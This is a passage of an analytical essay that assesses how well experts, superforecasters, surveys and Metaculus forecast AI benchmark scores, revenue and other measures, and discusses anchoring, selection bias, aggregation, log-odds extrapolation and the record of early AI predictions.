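The benchmark rows should be read differently from the Olympiad row. They seem to show the chance of a score at least as high as the one reached. If so, a well-calibrated group's figures would fall anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, with about one in ten below 10. Two of the superforecasters' three figures were below 10. The experts' figures of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent are all on the low side, but the last is close to the middle and the other two aren't remarkable. The experts were somewhat too cautious about the benchmarks, and the superforecasters were far too cautious.

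Superforecasters and experts both thought Olympiad gold very unlikely. Their Brier scores for that question, 0.95 and 0.84 respectively, make them look almost equally wrong. Their log scores, −3.8 and −2.5, show the difference more clearly, because the experts had given the outcome nearly four times as much probability.

Part of the experts' lead over superforecasters on MATH may come from knowing about Minerva's score of 50 per cent, which was published at about the time the opening-stage forecasts were due. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have heard about it in time. In that stage, superforecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance to a score above 55 per cent in 2024. They raised their forecasts in the later stages, but their final figures were still too low.

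Forecasters in the same tournament also made large errors in the opposite direction, overestimating progress in two climate technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

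In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Four AI questions are too few to show whether the specialists did better on them because they knew the subject or because specialists generally expect a lot from their own field. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group did no better than simple rules.

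### Betting on Olympiad gold

Before the tournament began, two well-known writers on AI risk had estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Paul Christiano gave 8 per cent (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16.

Christiano also said in advance how much he thought the outcome would show. Yudkowsky gave gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so a win would favour Yudkowsky's judgment by a factor of two, or one "bit" of evidence. If no AI won, the ratio of their probabilities would be 0.92 to 0.84, only about an eighth of a bit in Christiano's favour. Christiano thought it reasonable for observers to change their views very little, because neither man had thought carefully about the question. He described his forecast as a test of an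 intuition about a field in which he had never worked, with almost no trend to extrapolate.

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet. Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet drew on an official challenge that required developers to release the system publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky had objected that this requirement could exclude a capable system, and had restated his forecast to be about technical capability by the end of 2025. Christiano accepted that the question had resolved Yes.

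Yudkowsky was closer, but he too had thought gold unlikely. Some readers of the exchange came closer still. One put the chance of gold at 30 per cent. Another, a former Olympiad silver medallist who had served on the jury of a harder competition, argued that programs could probably already solve most of the geometry problems, and that with a lucky selection of problems a specialised system might win gold without being able to solve the hardest ones. A play-money market stood at 58 per cent until a trader who thought the price much too high bet it down to 40.

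One event is not enough to rank these forecasters. Informed forecasts of it ranged from the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent to the market's 58 per cent, and nearly all were below 50 per cent.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

By the end of 2024, some forecasters expected much faster progress. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The 421 respondents forecast five benchmark scores for the end of 2025, along with several measures of AI's risks and effects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published an analysis of the results.

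RE-Bench consists of machine learning engineering problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld covers everyday computer use. FrontierMath has hundreds of original mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days.

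| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
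| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Forecasts for the five benchmarks showed no strong bias in either direction. Respondents were nearly exact on two, too high on one and too low on two. Their 80 per cent intervals were also well calibrated on average, containing the outcome 81 per cent of the time. However, fewer than half of the respondents gave usable intervals, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

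The overall FrontierMath forecast of 40 per cent was almost exactly right, but it is less impressive when the responses are split by date. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best reported score from 2 to 24 per cent. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and o3 exceeded it before 2025 began. The median forecast made afterwards was about 10 points too high.

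The RE-Bench outcome of 1.13 comes from running one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low.

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88 per cent, but scores stopped near 81. Many respondents had reasoned that scores rise quickly once models start to make progress on a benchmark, and that laboratories were training their models specifically to do well on this one. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound and is somewhat puzzled by the shortfall. In its own runs, all the models together had solved 87 per cent of the problems, so a single model would have had to do better than all of them combined to reach the median forecast.

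Respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously, and 30 per cent for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50 per cent for each. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues had expected to resolve the weapons question as ambiguous, because OpenAI had changed its rating system. Without that question, the score improves to 0.14.

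These respondents were unusually bullish about AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Yet their worst forecast was for revenue, where their median was barely half the actual figure. They also expected public concern about technology to be about three times what it was. People who expect fast progress on benchmarks may therefore still forecast its effects too early or too late.

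### The LEAP panel and its 2026 outcomes

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is the best current source for comparing different kinds of forecaster, because they all answer the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* lists 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part. The organisers pay experts $2,000 a year to answer monthly surveys and give prizes for accuracy.

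In the first survey, in summer 2025, participants forecast the best score on FrontierMath, excluding its hardest tier. The median expert predicted 31 per cent for the end of 2025, 55 for the end of 2027 and 75 for the end of 2030. Superforecasters gave similar forecasts, and the public predicted 27, 38 and 50 for the same dates.

The end-of-2025 score was 40.7 per cent, higher than expected but within the middle half of the typical expert's range (23 to 41). The longer-range forecasts were much less accurate. According to Todd, the best score had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. The typical expert had given only a 25 per cent chance of a score above 93 by the end of 2030, so the score passed the optimistic end of a five-year forecast in little more than a year.

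Results on LiveCodeBench Pro overtook forecasts more quickly. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a score of 14 per cent on its hard problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so 33 per cent means five solved. The top four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. With so few problems, a model that solves two more gains 13 points, and it's hard to tell a large advance from a small one plus luck. Todd gives a figure of 53 per cent by the end of 2025. The problems change over time, so the two figures may come from different sets, but both are far above the 14 per cent that experts predicted for 2026.

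The panel has also forecast the time horizon that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, calculates for leading models. This is the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task. When the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) opened on 20 April 2026, the best horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast and was less than half an hour short of the other two.

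Skilled forecasters who follow AI closely also underestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, published new forecasts in mid-January 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) acknowledges that her forecast for METR's time horizon at 50 per cent success already looked "clearly too conservative" by early March.

#### Comparing the groups

In October 2026 Todd compared how the groups' forecasts had done over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that experts had underestimated it by less, and that company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July.

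Todd, a member of the panel, also scored his own forecasts. He had predicted 32 per cent on FrontierMath and 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026, both far too low. His forecast of 6 hours for METR's horizon at 80 per cent success looked on track. His forecast of $225 billion for the leading laboratories' revenue was the only one he thought might prove too high.

Several of these comparisons check forecasts for 2026 or 2030 before the target date, when only forecasts that were too low can have been proved wrong. This biases the comparisons toward finding that forecasts expected progress too late. Forecasts for the end of 2025 don't have this problem, and they were also too low, but by less. Experts were about 10 points too low on FrontierMath, and most panellists expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks, while the actual figure was 5.7 per cent.

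Todd's ordering of the groups fits the older forecasts better than the newest ones. In the panel's first three surveys, the public predicted significantly less progress than experts in 71 per cent of the comparisons and more in 21 per cent. But superforecasters may no longer expect slower progress than experts, if they ever did. In the spring of 2026, their median year for AI to reach an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimates of AI's overall importance about twice as much as experts had.

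### Starting from an old score

One explanation for late forecasts is anchoring, in which people start from a number they see and adjust too little. A participant in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament suspected this had happened on Hypermind, which displayed current scores beside the questions.

Two of the starting values in the AI Digest survey were out of date, so the survey can be used to estimate roughly how much outdated values affect forecasts. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35 per cent, not knowing that a government institute had already measured 45 per cent. The median forecast was 62 per cent, 27 points above the starting value. Adding 27 points to the correct value gives 72 per cent, which would have halved the error.

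The starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Applying the median forecast's implied growth of 3.4 times to this later figure gives about $22 billion, which removes 40 per cent of the error. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew 4.8 times in a year, faster than the median forecast implied.

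Anchoring can also make forecasts too high. When o3 raised the best FrontierMath score by 22 points, the median forecast rose by about 40 points, an overreaction to a single announcement that left it too high. Epoch AI's analyst made a similar mistake, expecting in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50 per cent by the end of the year. Forecasters who rely heavily on the latest result will be too low just before a jump and may be too high just after one, so the direction of a survey's error can depend on its date.

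### Expecting a fast trend to slow down

LEAP's forecasts better support another explanation, that forecasters saw the trend but doubted it would last. The best FrontierMath score had risen from 1 per cent in June 2024 to 19 per cent in April 2025, or about 1.8 points a month. The median expert's forecasts imply 1.4 points a month for the rest of 2025, 1.0 in 2026 and 2027, and less than 0.6 from then until 2030.

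The experts expected progress to start slowing when four fifths of the problems were still unsolved, well before the top of the scale, where some slowing would be reasonable because only the hardest problems are left. Consistent with this, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) found that people with low forecasts commonly wrote that the fastest progress was already "behind us", and many doubted that existing designs could manage advanced mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that many of the low forecasters on the Millennium Prize Problems argued from the past rate of one problem solved in 25 years.

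Todd explains his own mistakes in much the same way. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often chose a number about halfway between. That was a sensible response to uncertainty, and it would have looked good if progress had slowed. It's a bias only if forecasters keep choosing the midpoint after the faster trend has held.

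He adds that he had misread how scores rise. On the curve he has in mind, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20, so scores can rise slowly at first and then quickly in the middle. This is a good reason not to extrapolate low scores in a straight line, but it explains little of the FrontierMath surprise. Between April and December 2025 the score rose from 19 to 40.7 per cent. Another rise of the same number of points would have brought it to 62 by September 2026, and an S-shaped curve, which multiplies the odds of solving a problem by the same factor in each period, would have brought it to 67. The actual score was 94, so most of the gap came from progress speeding up.

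### Who chose to take part

For FrontierMath scores at the end of 2025, the AI Digest respondents gave a median forecast of 40 per cent and the LEAP experts gave 31 per cent. The experts answered about half a year later, which should have given them an advantage. They started from a lower figure, 19 per cent as measured by Epoch AI instead of OpenAI's own 24 per cent, but that explains only about half of the difference between the medians.

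The rest may come from who answered. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and attracted people who expected AI to advance quickly. Nine in ten thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2040, and three quarters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. In a year of fast progress, a group like that will predict benchmark results well whether or not its members are good forecasters. Those who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the results slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

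LEAP's organisers checked their own panel for this kind of selection. Of the experts who took part, 28 per cent had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, compared with 14 per cent of those invited. Employees of the leading laboratories made up 8 per cent of participants, compared with 18 per cent of those invited. Reweighting the answers to match the invited group made no meaningful difference. This suggests that the panel's forecasts weren't low because of who accepted, although weighting can't correct for differences that the organisers didn't record.

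In 2023, the experts in the tournament did better than Steinhardt had expected from talking to colleagues. He thought this might be partly because experts willing to register a forecast were more accurate than those who weren't, but also partly because the forecasters made more effort. His earlier impressions came from hallway conversations, whereas forecasters in the tournament had to give exact numbers and were paid for good ones.

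Selection bias among respondents seems a better explanation for the one AI Digest forecast that was far too high. In late 2024 about 0.4 per cent of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median respondent expected that share to be 2 per cent a year later, and some expected more than 5, citing job losses and growing worry about AI safety. People who read an AI newsletter and fear a catastrophe are likely to overestimate how many others share their concern. Epoch AI suggests that many respondents may instead have expected a small number and picked a round one.

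## Whether forecasters beat simple rules

A forecaster can be accurate and still do no better than a simple rule. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance to each of a hundred questions about whether the record on some obscure benchmark will double within a week, and two of the records do. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.026, which looks very good, but answering "no" every time would have scored a better 0.020.

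Skill is accuracy beyond what a simple rule achieves on the same questions. A simple rule is a mechanical forecast, such as "no change" or "the trend continues". With Brier scores, a common measure is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / rule's score)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one who only matches the rule gets 0. The forecaster above gets −0.3. Someone who scores 0.20 on questions where half the events happen has a skill of 0.2 compared with always saying 50 per cent, although their raw score is nearly eight times worse than that forecaster's. The result depends heavily on the rule used for comparison, since always saying 50 per cent is easy to beat on most sets of questions, while a trend line can be hard to beat.

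### The Metaculus AI progress tournament

The largest set of resolved numeric forecasts about AI from before ChatGPT comes from a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Its 111 questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of new papers in various subfields, and economic indicators such as share prices. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. He scored the "Metaculus prediction" as it stood when each question closed. This prediction combines individual forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and adjusts the result towards greater confidence.

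The tournament forecasts had a mean log score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on the site. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the permitted range scores zero. If the scores use natural logarithms, the tournament forecasts typically put about twice as much probability near the right answer as an even spread would, and the site's forecasts in general put nearly nine times as much. About 70 per cent of the tournament forecasts beat the even spread, which uses no knowledge of AI.

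The comparison with 2.17 isn't entirely fair, because whoever writes a question also chooses its range, and a very wide range makes an even spread easy to beat. Prieto suggests that the AI questions may have been harder or attracted less careful forecasting. An earlier and smaller Metaculus series, with top forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.766 on its 11 continuous questions, but that is too few questions to support a firm conclusion.

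Four of the 69 questions contributed half of the total behind the average log score of 0.701. Two of those four were about the best machine score on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and both resolved at the bottom of the permitted range. The median forecast for February 2023 was 34 times too high, but the forecast still earned a log score of 5.34 because it had a sharp spike at the bottom of the range, where the result fell. Two questions about graphics cards, whose prices had soared, lowered the average by 0.2.

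#### Where the outcomes fell

Prieto measured the direction of error by finding each outcome's percentile in its forecast distribution. An outcome was at the 80th percentile if the forecast had put 80 per cent of its probability below it. He reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress. If forecasts are well calibrated, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Forecasters expected too little progress if the percentiles bunch near the top, and too much if they bunch near the bottom.

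A statistical test on all 69 questions together found no departure from an even spread, but the average positions in the data look very different across categories.

| Kind of question | Questions | Average percentile of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 63 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37 |
| Computing power | 10 | 24 |
| Number of papers | 17 | 23 |

Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and paper counts. About half of the benchmark results were in the top quarter of the forecast distribution, and 15 of the 17 paper counts were below the median forecast. The economic forecasts were also somewhat high, but chance could explain that. An earlier check, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, found no overall bias in 16 numeric questions, 8 of which resolved faster than predicted, but opposite biases on different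 types of question could easily have cancelled out.

These 69 results are not fully independent. Many questions covered the same benchmark or subfield at three successive dates, so one surprise could count three times. Prieto also doubted that some of the non-benchmark measures had much to do with AI. The supercomputers on one list mostly run numerical simulations, and counts of papers over six months may depend on when conferences are held.

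In their largest misses, forecasters predicted much as a simple rule would, and often chose the wrong rule. On One Billion Word, a test of how well a program predicts text, the weighted forecast had a narrow peak at a record set a few days before the question closed. This was close to predicting no change, but a better result followed. For the number of papers on natural language processing in 2021, forecasters seem to have assumed that exponential growth would continue. They expected 9,582 papers, but the actual number was 8,066.

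### The dispute over Metaculus' Brier score

The tournament used continuous questions, but Metaculus also has a record on yes-or-no questions about AI. That record was disputed in the spring of 2023, after *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* pointed out that the site's own track record page gave the community forecast a Brier score of 0.237 in the "artificial intelligence" category, against 0.126 for all questions. The post described the AI forecasts as performing "close to randomly", since always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25.

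Metaculus responded with a review of 152 resolved AI questions from four overlapping categories instead of one. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the community forecast scored 0.207 and the weighted Metaculus prediction scored 0.182. Metaculus scored the 88 continuous questions with the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better. The community forecast scored 0.096 and the weighted prediction 0.103, compared with 0.172 for an evenly spread forecast.

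Most of the disagreement about the score of 0.207 is over which questions count as AI questions, but there is also disagreement about what the score means. Metaculus argued that perfectly calibrated forecasts could score 0.207 if many of the questions had very uncertain outcomes. In a simulation that assumed the community's average forecasts were exactly right, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

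This is a good defence of the community's calibration, but a well-calibrated forecaster can still have little skill. The community's Brier score of 0.207 gives it a skill score of 0.17 relative to always forecasting 50 per cent, which is better than chance, but not by much.

A slightly more demanding test came from Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*. He used Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of a Yes from how often earlier questions in the same categories resolved Yes:

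p = (1 + number resolved Yes) / (2 + number resolved)

If 3 of 8 earlier questions resolved Yes, the rule gives a probability of 4/10, or 40 per cent. It uses only information that was available when the question appeared.

| Questions | Laplace's rule | Community | Weighted Metaculus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.248 | 0.210 | 0.160 |
| All | 0.247 | 0.127 | 0.122 |

The exact figures deserve some caution because the rows use slightly different sets of questions, and the 0.160 is better than the 0.182 in the site's own review. Still, the rule did equally badly on AI questions and on questions in general, while the community's skill relative to the rule was 0.15 on AI and 0.49 overall. Metaculus suspected that AI questions are intrinsically harder. They may be, but the difficulty isn't visible in how often the events happened, so it would have to come from a shortage of other useful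 evidence.

Giving more weight to forecasters with good records helped a great deal on the yes-or-no AI questions, but the plain community forecast scored slightly better on the continuous ones. A Metaculus researcher explained in the discussion that the community had been overconfident on its worst continuous AI questions, and that making those forecasts even more confident made them worse.

### "No change" and "the trend continues"

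In the 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters, individual forecasters did not beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's analysis of the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Many of those questions asked about unlikely events that did not occur, or about quantities that move slowly. If a quantity moves by 1 per cent a year, a forecast of no change is off by only 1 per cent after a year, and a forecaster who tries to account for possible disruptions has many more ways to increase that error than to reduce it.

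Only four of the 38 questions were about AI, so this result is weak evidence about benchmark forecasts, where predicting "no change" has usually been very inaccurate. The AI Digest survey for 2025 can be compared directly with a mechanical forecast of three of the same benchmarks, which Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published in February 2025, a few weeks after the survey closed.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six forecasting methods and selects one based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a rating like a chess player's, and the best ratings had risen in a nearly straight line over time. The method extends that line to predict a future rating, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert the rating into a benchmark score. In tests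 on older models, its typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for fitting an S-curve directly to release dates.

| Benchmark | No change | Mechanical trend | Survey median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 72% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The outcomes and survey medians come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The mechanical forecasts are for January 2026, close enough to the end of 2025 to compare them. The respondents easily beat a forecast of no change on Cybench and RE-Bench. They also beat it on SWE-bench Verified, though only narrowly if the starting point is the 72 per cent that OpenAI's o3 reached while the survey was open.

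The respondents did slightly worse than the mechanical trend on two benchmarks and far better on RE-Bench. For the first two, Pimpale and colleagues could include the best publicly reported results in the trend, but for RE-Bench they had only results from models in a basic set-up, without extra tuning for the test. People may therefore have added a lot to the forecasts only where the trend lacked decent data, though three benchmarks are too few to establish this.

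### What taking the median adds

In the 2022 tournament, replacing individual forecasts with their median raised accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, so combining forecasts improved accuracy several times more than choosing which group to ask. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of no change, but the medians did not beat extrapolation of the trend.

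The arithmetic is easiest to see with the mean, for which an exact identity holds:

(mean forecast − outcome)² = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three people forecast scores of 20, 30 and 70 per cent, and the actual score is 50. Their average squared error is 567 and the variance of their forecasts is 467. The squared error of the mean forecast, 40, is the difference between these two figures, 100. No such identity holds for the median, 30, but its squared error of 400 is still lower than the individuals' average. The median also has the advantage that one absurd forecast can't move it far.

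Now suppose the three forecasts are 10, 20 and 30, and the result is 50. The average squared error is 967, the variance is 67, and the mean forecast still has a squared error of 900. Combining forecasts removes only the errors that people don't share. In the same tournament, nearly everyone's forecast for MATH was too low, and no average of the forecasts would have been as high as the result.

Adding forecasters eventually stops improving a forecast. Prieto found no relation between accuracy and the number of forecasters on a question. Nearly all his questions had between 25 and 100 forecasters, which is probably enough that adding another would make little difference.

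### Extrapolating a benchmark score on two scales

"The trend continues" is not a complete rule until someone chooses a scale. On a straight line, a score gains the same number of percentage points in each period. The usual alternative is the log-odds scale, where a score s (as a fraction) becomes

L = ln(s / (1 − s))

A score of 50 per cent is 0 on this scale, 10 per cent is −2.2 and 90 per cent is +2.2. If L rises at a constant rate, the percentage score follows an S-shaped curve.

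FrontierMath can illustrate what each version of the rule would have given for September 2026. The best score was 2 per cent before the o3 announcement in December 2024, and 40.7 per cent at the end of 2025, nine months before the forecast date.

On the straight line, the gain in 2025 was 38.7 points. Three quarters of that is 29 points, so the forecast is 40.7 + 29 ≈ 70 per cent.

On the log-odds scale, 2 per cent is −3.89 and 40.7 per cent is −0.38, a gain of 3.51 in the year. Three quarters of that is 2.64, which takes L to 2.26. Converting back,

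s = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.26)) ≈ 91 per cent

According to Todd, the actual figure was 94. The apparent success of log-odds depends on the starting point, and an analyst could equally well have started from o3's 24 per cent.

| Starting point | Straight line | Log-odds | Score by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, June 2024 | 61% | 85% | 94% |
| 2%, end of 2024, without o3 | 70% | 91% | 94% |
| 24%, end of 2024, with o3 | 53% | 55% | 94% |

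The log-odds scale was better from every starting point, but the choice of starting point mattered more than the choice of scale. The starting point also affects the explanation, because someone who starts at 2 per cent sees 2026 as the continuation of an ordinary S-curve, while someone who starts at 24 per cent has to conclude that progress sped up.

The same rule did badly on MATH. The record rose from about 7 per cent to 50.3 in the year to June 2022. Another year at that pace gives 94 per cent on a straight line and 93 on the log-odds scale, but the result in June 2023 was 69.6. A forecast of no change would have been closer, with an error of 19 points instead of 23 or 24. Steinhardt's judgement-based forecast was better than all three, evidently because he didn't expect another jump as large as Minerva's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* objects more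 generally that extrapolation can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus because it assumes continuity.

#### Near 0 and 100 per cent

The two scales differ most at the ends. A straight line eventually passes 100 per cent, which no system can score. Some AI Digest respondents also forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI estimates is the theoretical maximum.

The log-odds scale avoids impossible scores, but near zero it turns tiny differences into large ones. Going from 1 to 2 per cent counts for about as much as going from 50 to 67, although on a test of 300 problems the first gain means solving only three more. A score of zero becomes minus infinity, which cannot be extrapolated. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve, and that a new benchmark tends to look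 harder than it is when it has few good scores.

The lowest meaningful score on a test may not be zero. Random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test scores 25 per cent on average, so a score of 28 per cent reflects almost no ability. Before using log-odds, a forecaster should measure progress from the guessing level. A score of 28 per cent then becomes 3/75, or 4 per cent of the possible gain.

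Faulty questions limit scores near the top of a benchmark's range. If 6 per cent of the answers in the marking key are wrong, an excellent system will stall near 94 per cent, and a log-odds extrapolation towards 100 will be too high. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted several curves to the best scores on well-known benchmarks and estimated that scores level off at 94 per cent on MMLU and 92 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. These estimates rest on seven and eight data points respectively. The S-shaped curve fitted the MMLU scores barely better than a straight line, and the line fitted the MATH scores best, so forecasters often can't tell from past scores which scale to use.

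Once a benchmark score is close to its ceiling, predicting no change is very accurate, so even a good forecast of the score is of little use. Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by combining 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale with no upper limit. On that scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A forecaster can extend that trend and convert the result into a score on any of the benchmarks, but this assumes that one number can capture what models can do.

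### Whether skill lasts over longer horizons

Forecasts about the next few months are the easiest to score, but the ones people most want are usually about the next ten or twenty years. Prieto found no decline in accuracy as the horizon grew, even after accounting for the kind of question.

This null result does not rule out a large decline in accuracy. The 95 per cent interval for the change in log score ran from −0.002 to 0.002 per day. Over a year, that allows a change of 0.73 in either direction, which is more than the average score of 0.701. The data are therefore compatible with the forecasters losing their entire advantage over an even spread within a year, and also with no decline. The resolved questions had horizons of between four months and two years.

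On Metaculus' yes-or-no AI questions, the community's forecasts were less accurate further from resolution, while the weighted Metaculus prediction appeared to be more accurate. The community's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.205 one month before resolution, 0.240 at six months and 0.254 at a year, when it was no better than answering 50 per cent to every question. The weighted prediction scored 0.142, 0.119 and 0.107 at the same horizons. Only 13 questions had been open long enough for the one-year figures, compared with 40 for the one-month figures, and questions that stay open for a long time tend to be of a different kind. For five-year horizons, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions on any subject.

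The best short-run forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not share a view of the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks, and none was statistically significant. If the best short-run forecasters had all thought catastrophe unlikely by 2100, that would have been some reason to think so too.

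This result removes one common argument, that superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk deserve extra trust because of their record. It doesn't show that short-run skill is useless over longer horizons, since nobody yet knows which long-run forecasts are right. The participants' accuracy also differed so little that a real relationship would have been hard to detect, and most of the questions used to measure accuracy had nothing to do with AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* finds only limited evidence that superforecasters' advantage extends to technical subjects like AI or to long-range forecasts.

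The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance, and experts gave it 9 per cent.

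## Dated predictions by individuals and scenario writers

Surveys and tournaments start with a list of questions, so someone can later score every one, but predictions in speeches, interviews and blog posts have no such list. The ones available for checking are mostly those people remembered, and people remember a bold claim that failed more easily than a modest one that came true.

Selective memory can badly distort a forecasting record. Suppose a group of well-known people made 100 dated predictions and 60 came true. If the public remembers half of the failures and a tenth of the successes, it will recall 20 failures and 6 successes, and conclude that the group is wrong more than three quarters of the time. Admirers who remember mainly the successes will overestimate the group's accuracy.

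### The early record

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell, a fellow AI pioneer. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their four predictions for the next ten years. They predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". They also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem, and a computer to write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Finally, they predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about computer programs.

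The chess prediction failed, since IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion Garry Kasparov until 1997, 30 years after the deadline. When the theorem prediction came true depends on which theorems count as important. The Erdős result of May 2026 certainly counts, and it came more than 58 years late, though a lenient judge could pick an earlier result. The music prediction is harder to judge. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and Simon told the audience that a competent judge found the results aesthetically interesting, so whether the prediction came true depends mostly on how many critics have to agree.

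In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask where the prediction had appeared, mentioning only chess. Simon pointed out that there had been four predictions, called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology", and said that he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). That verdict makes sense only if predictions are judged by their direction and not by their dates.

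In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, traced many early predictions to their original sources to check the common view that AI researchers have always promised too much. He found that researchers were indeed optimistic between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate their optimism.

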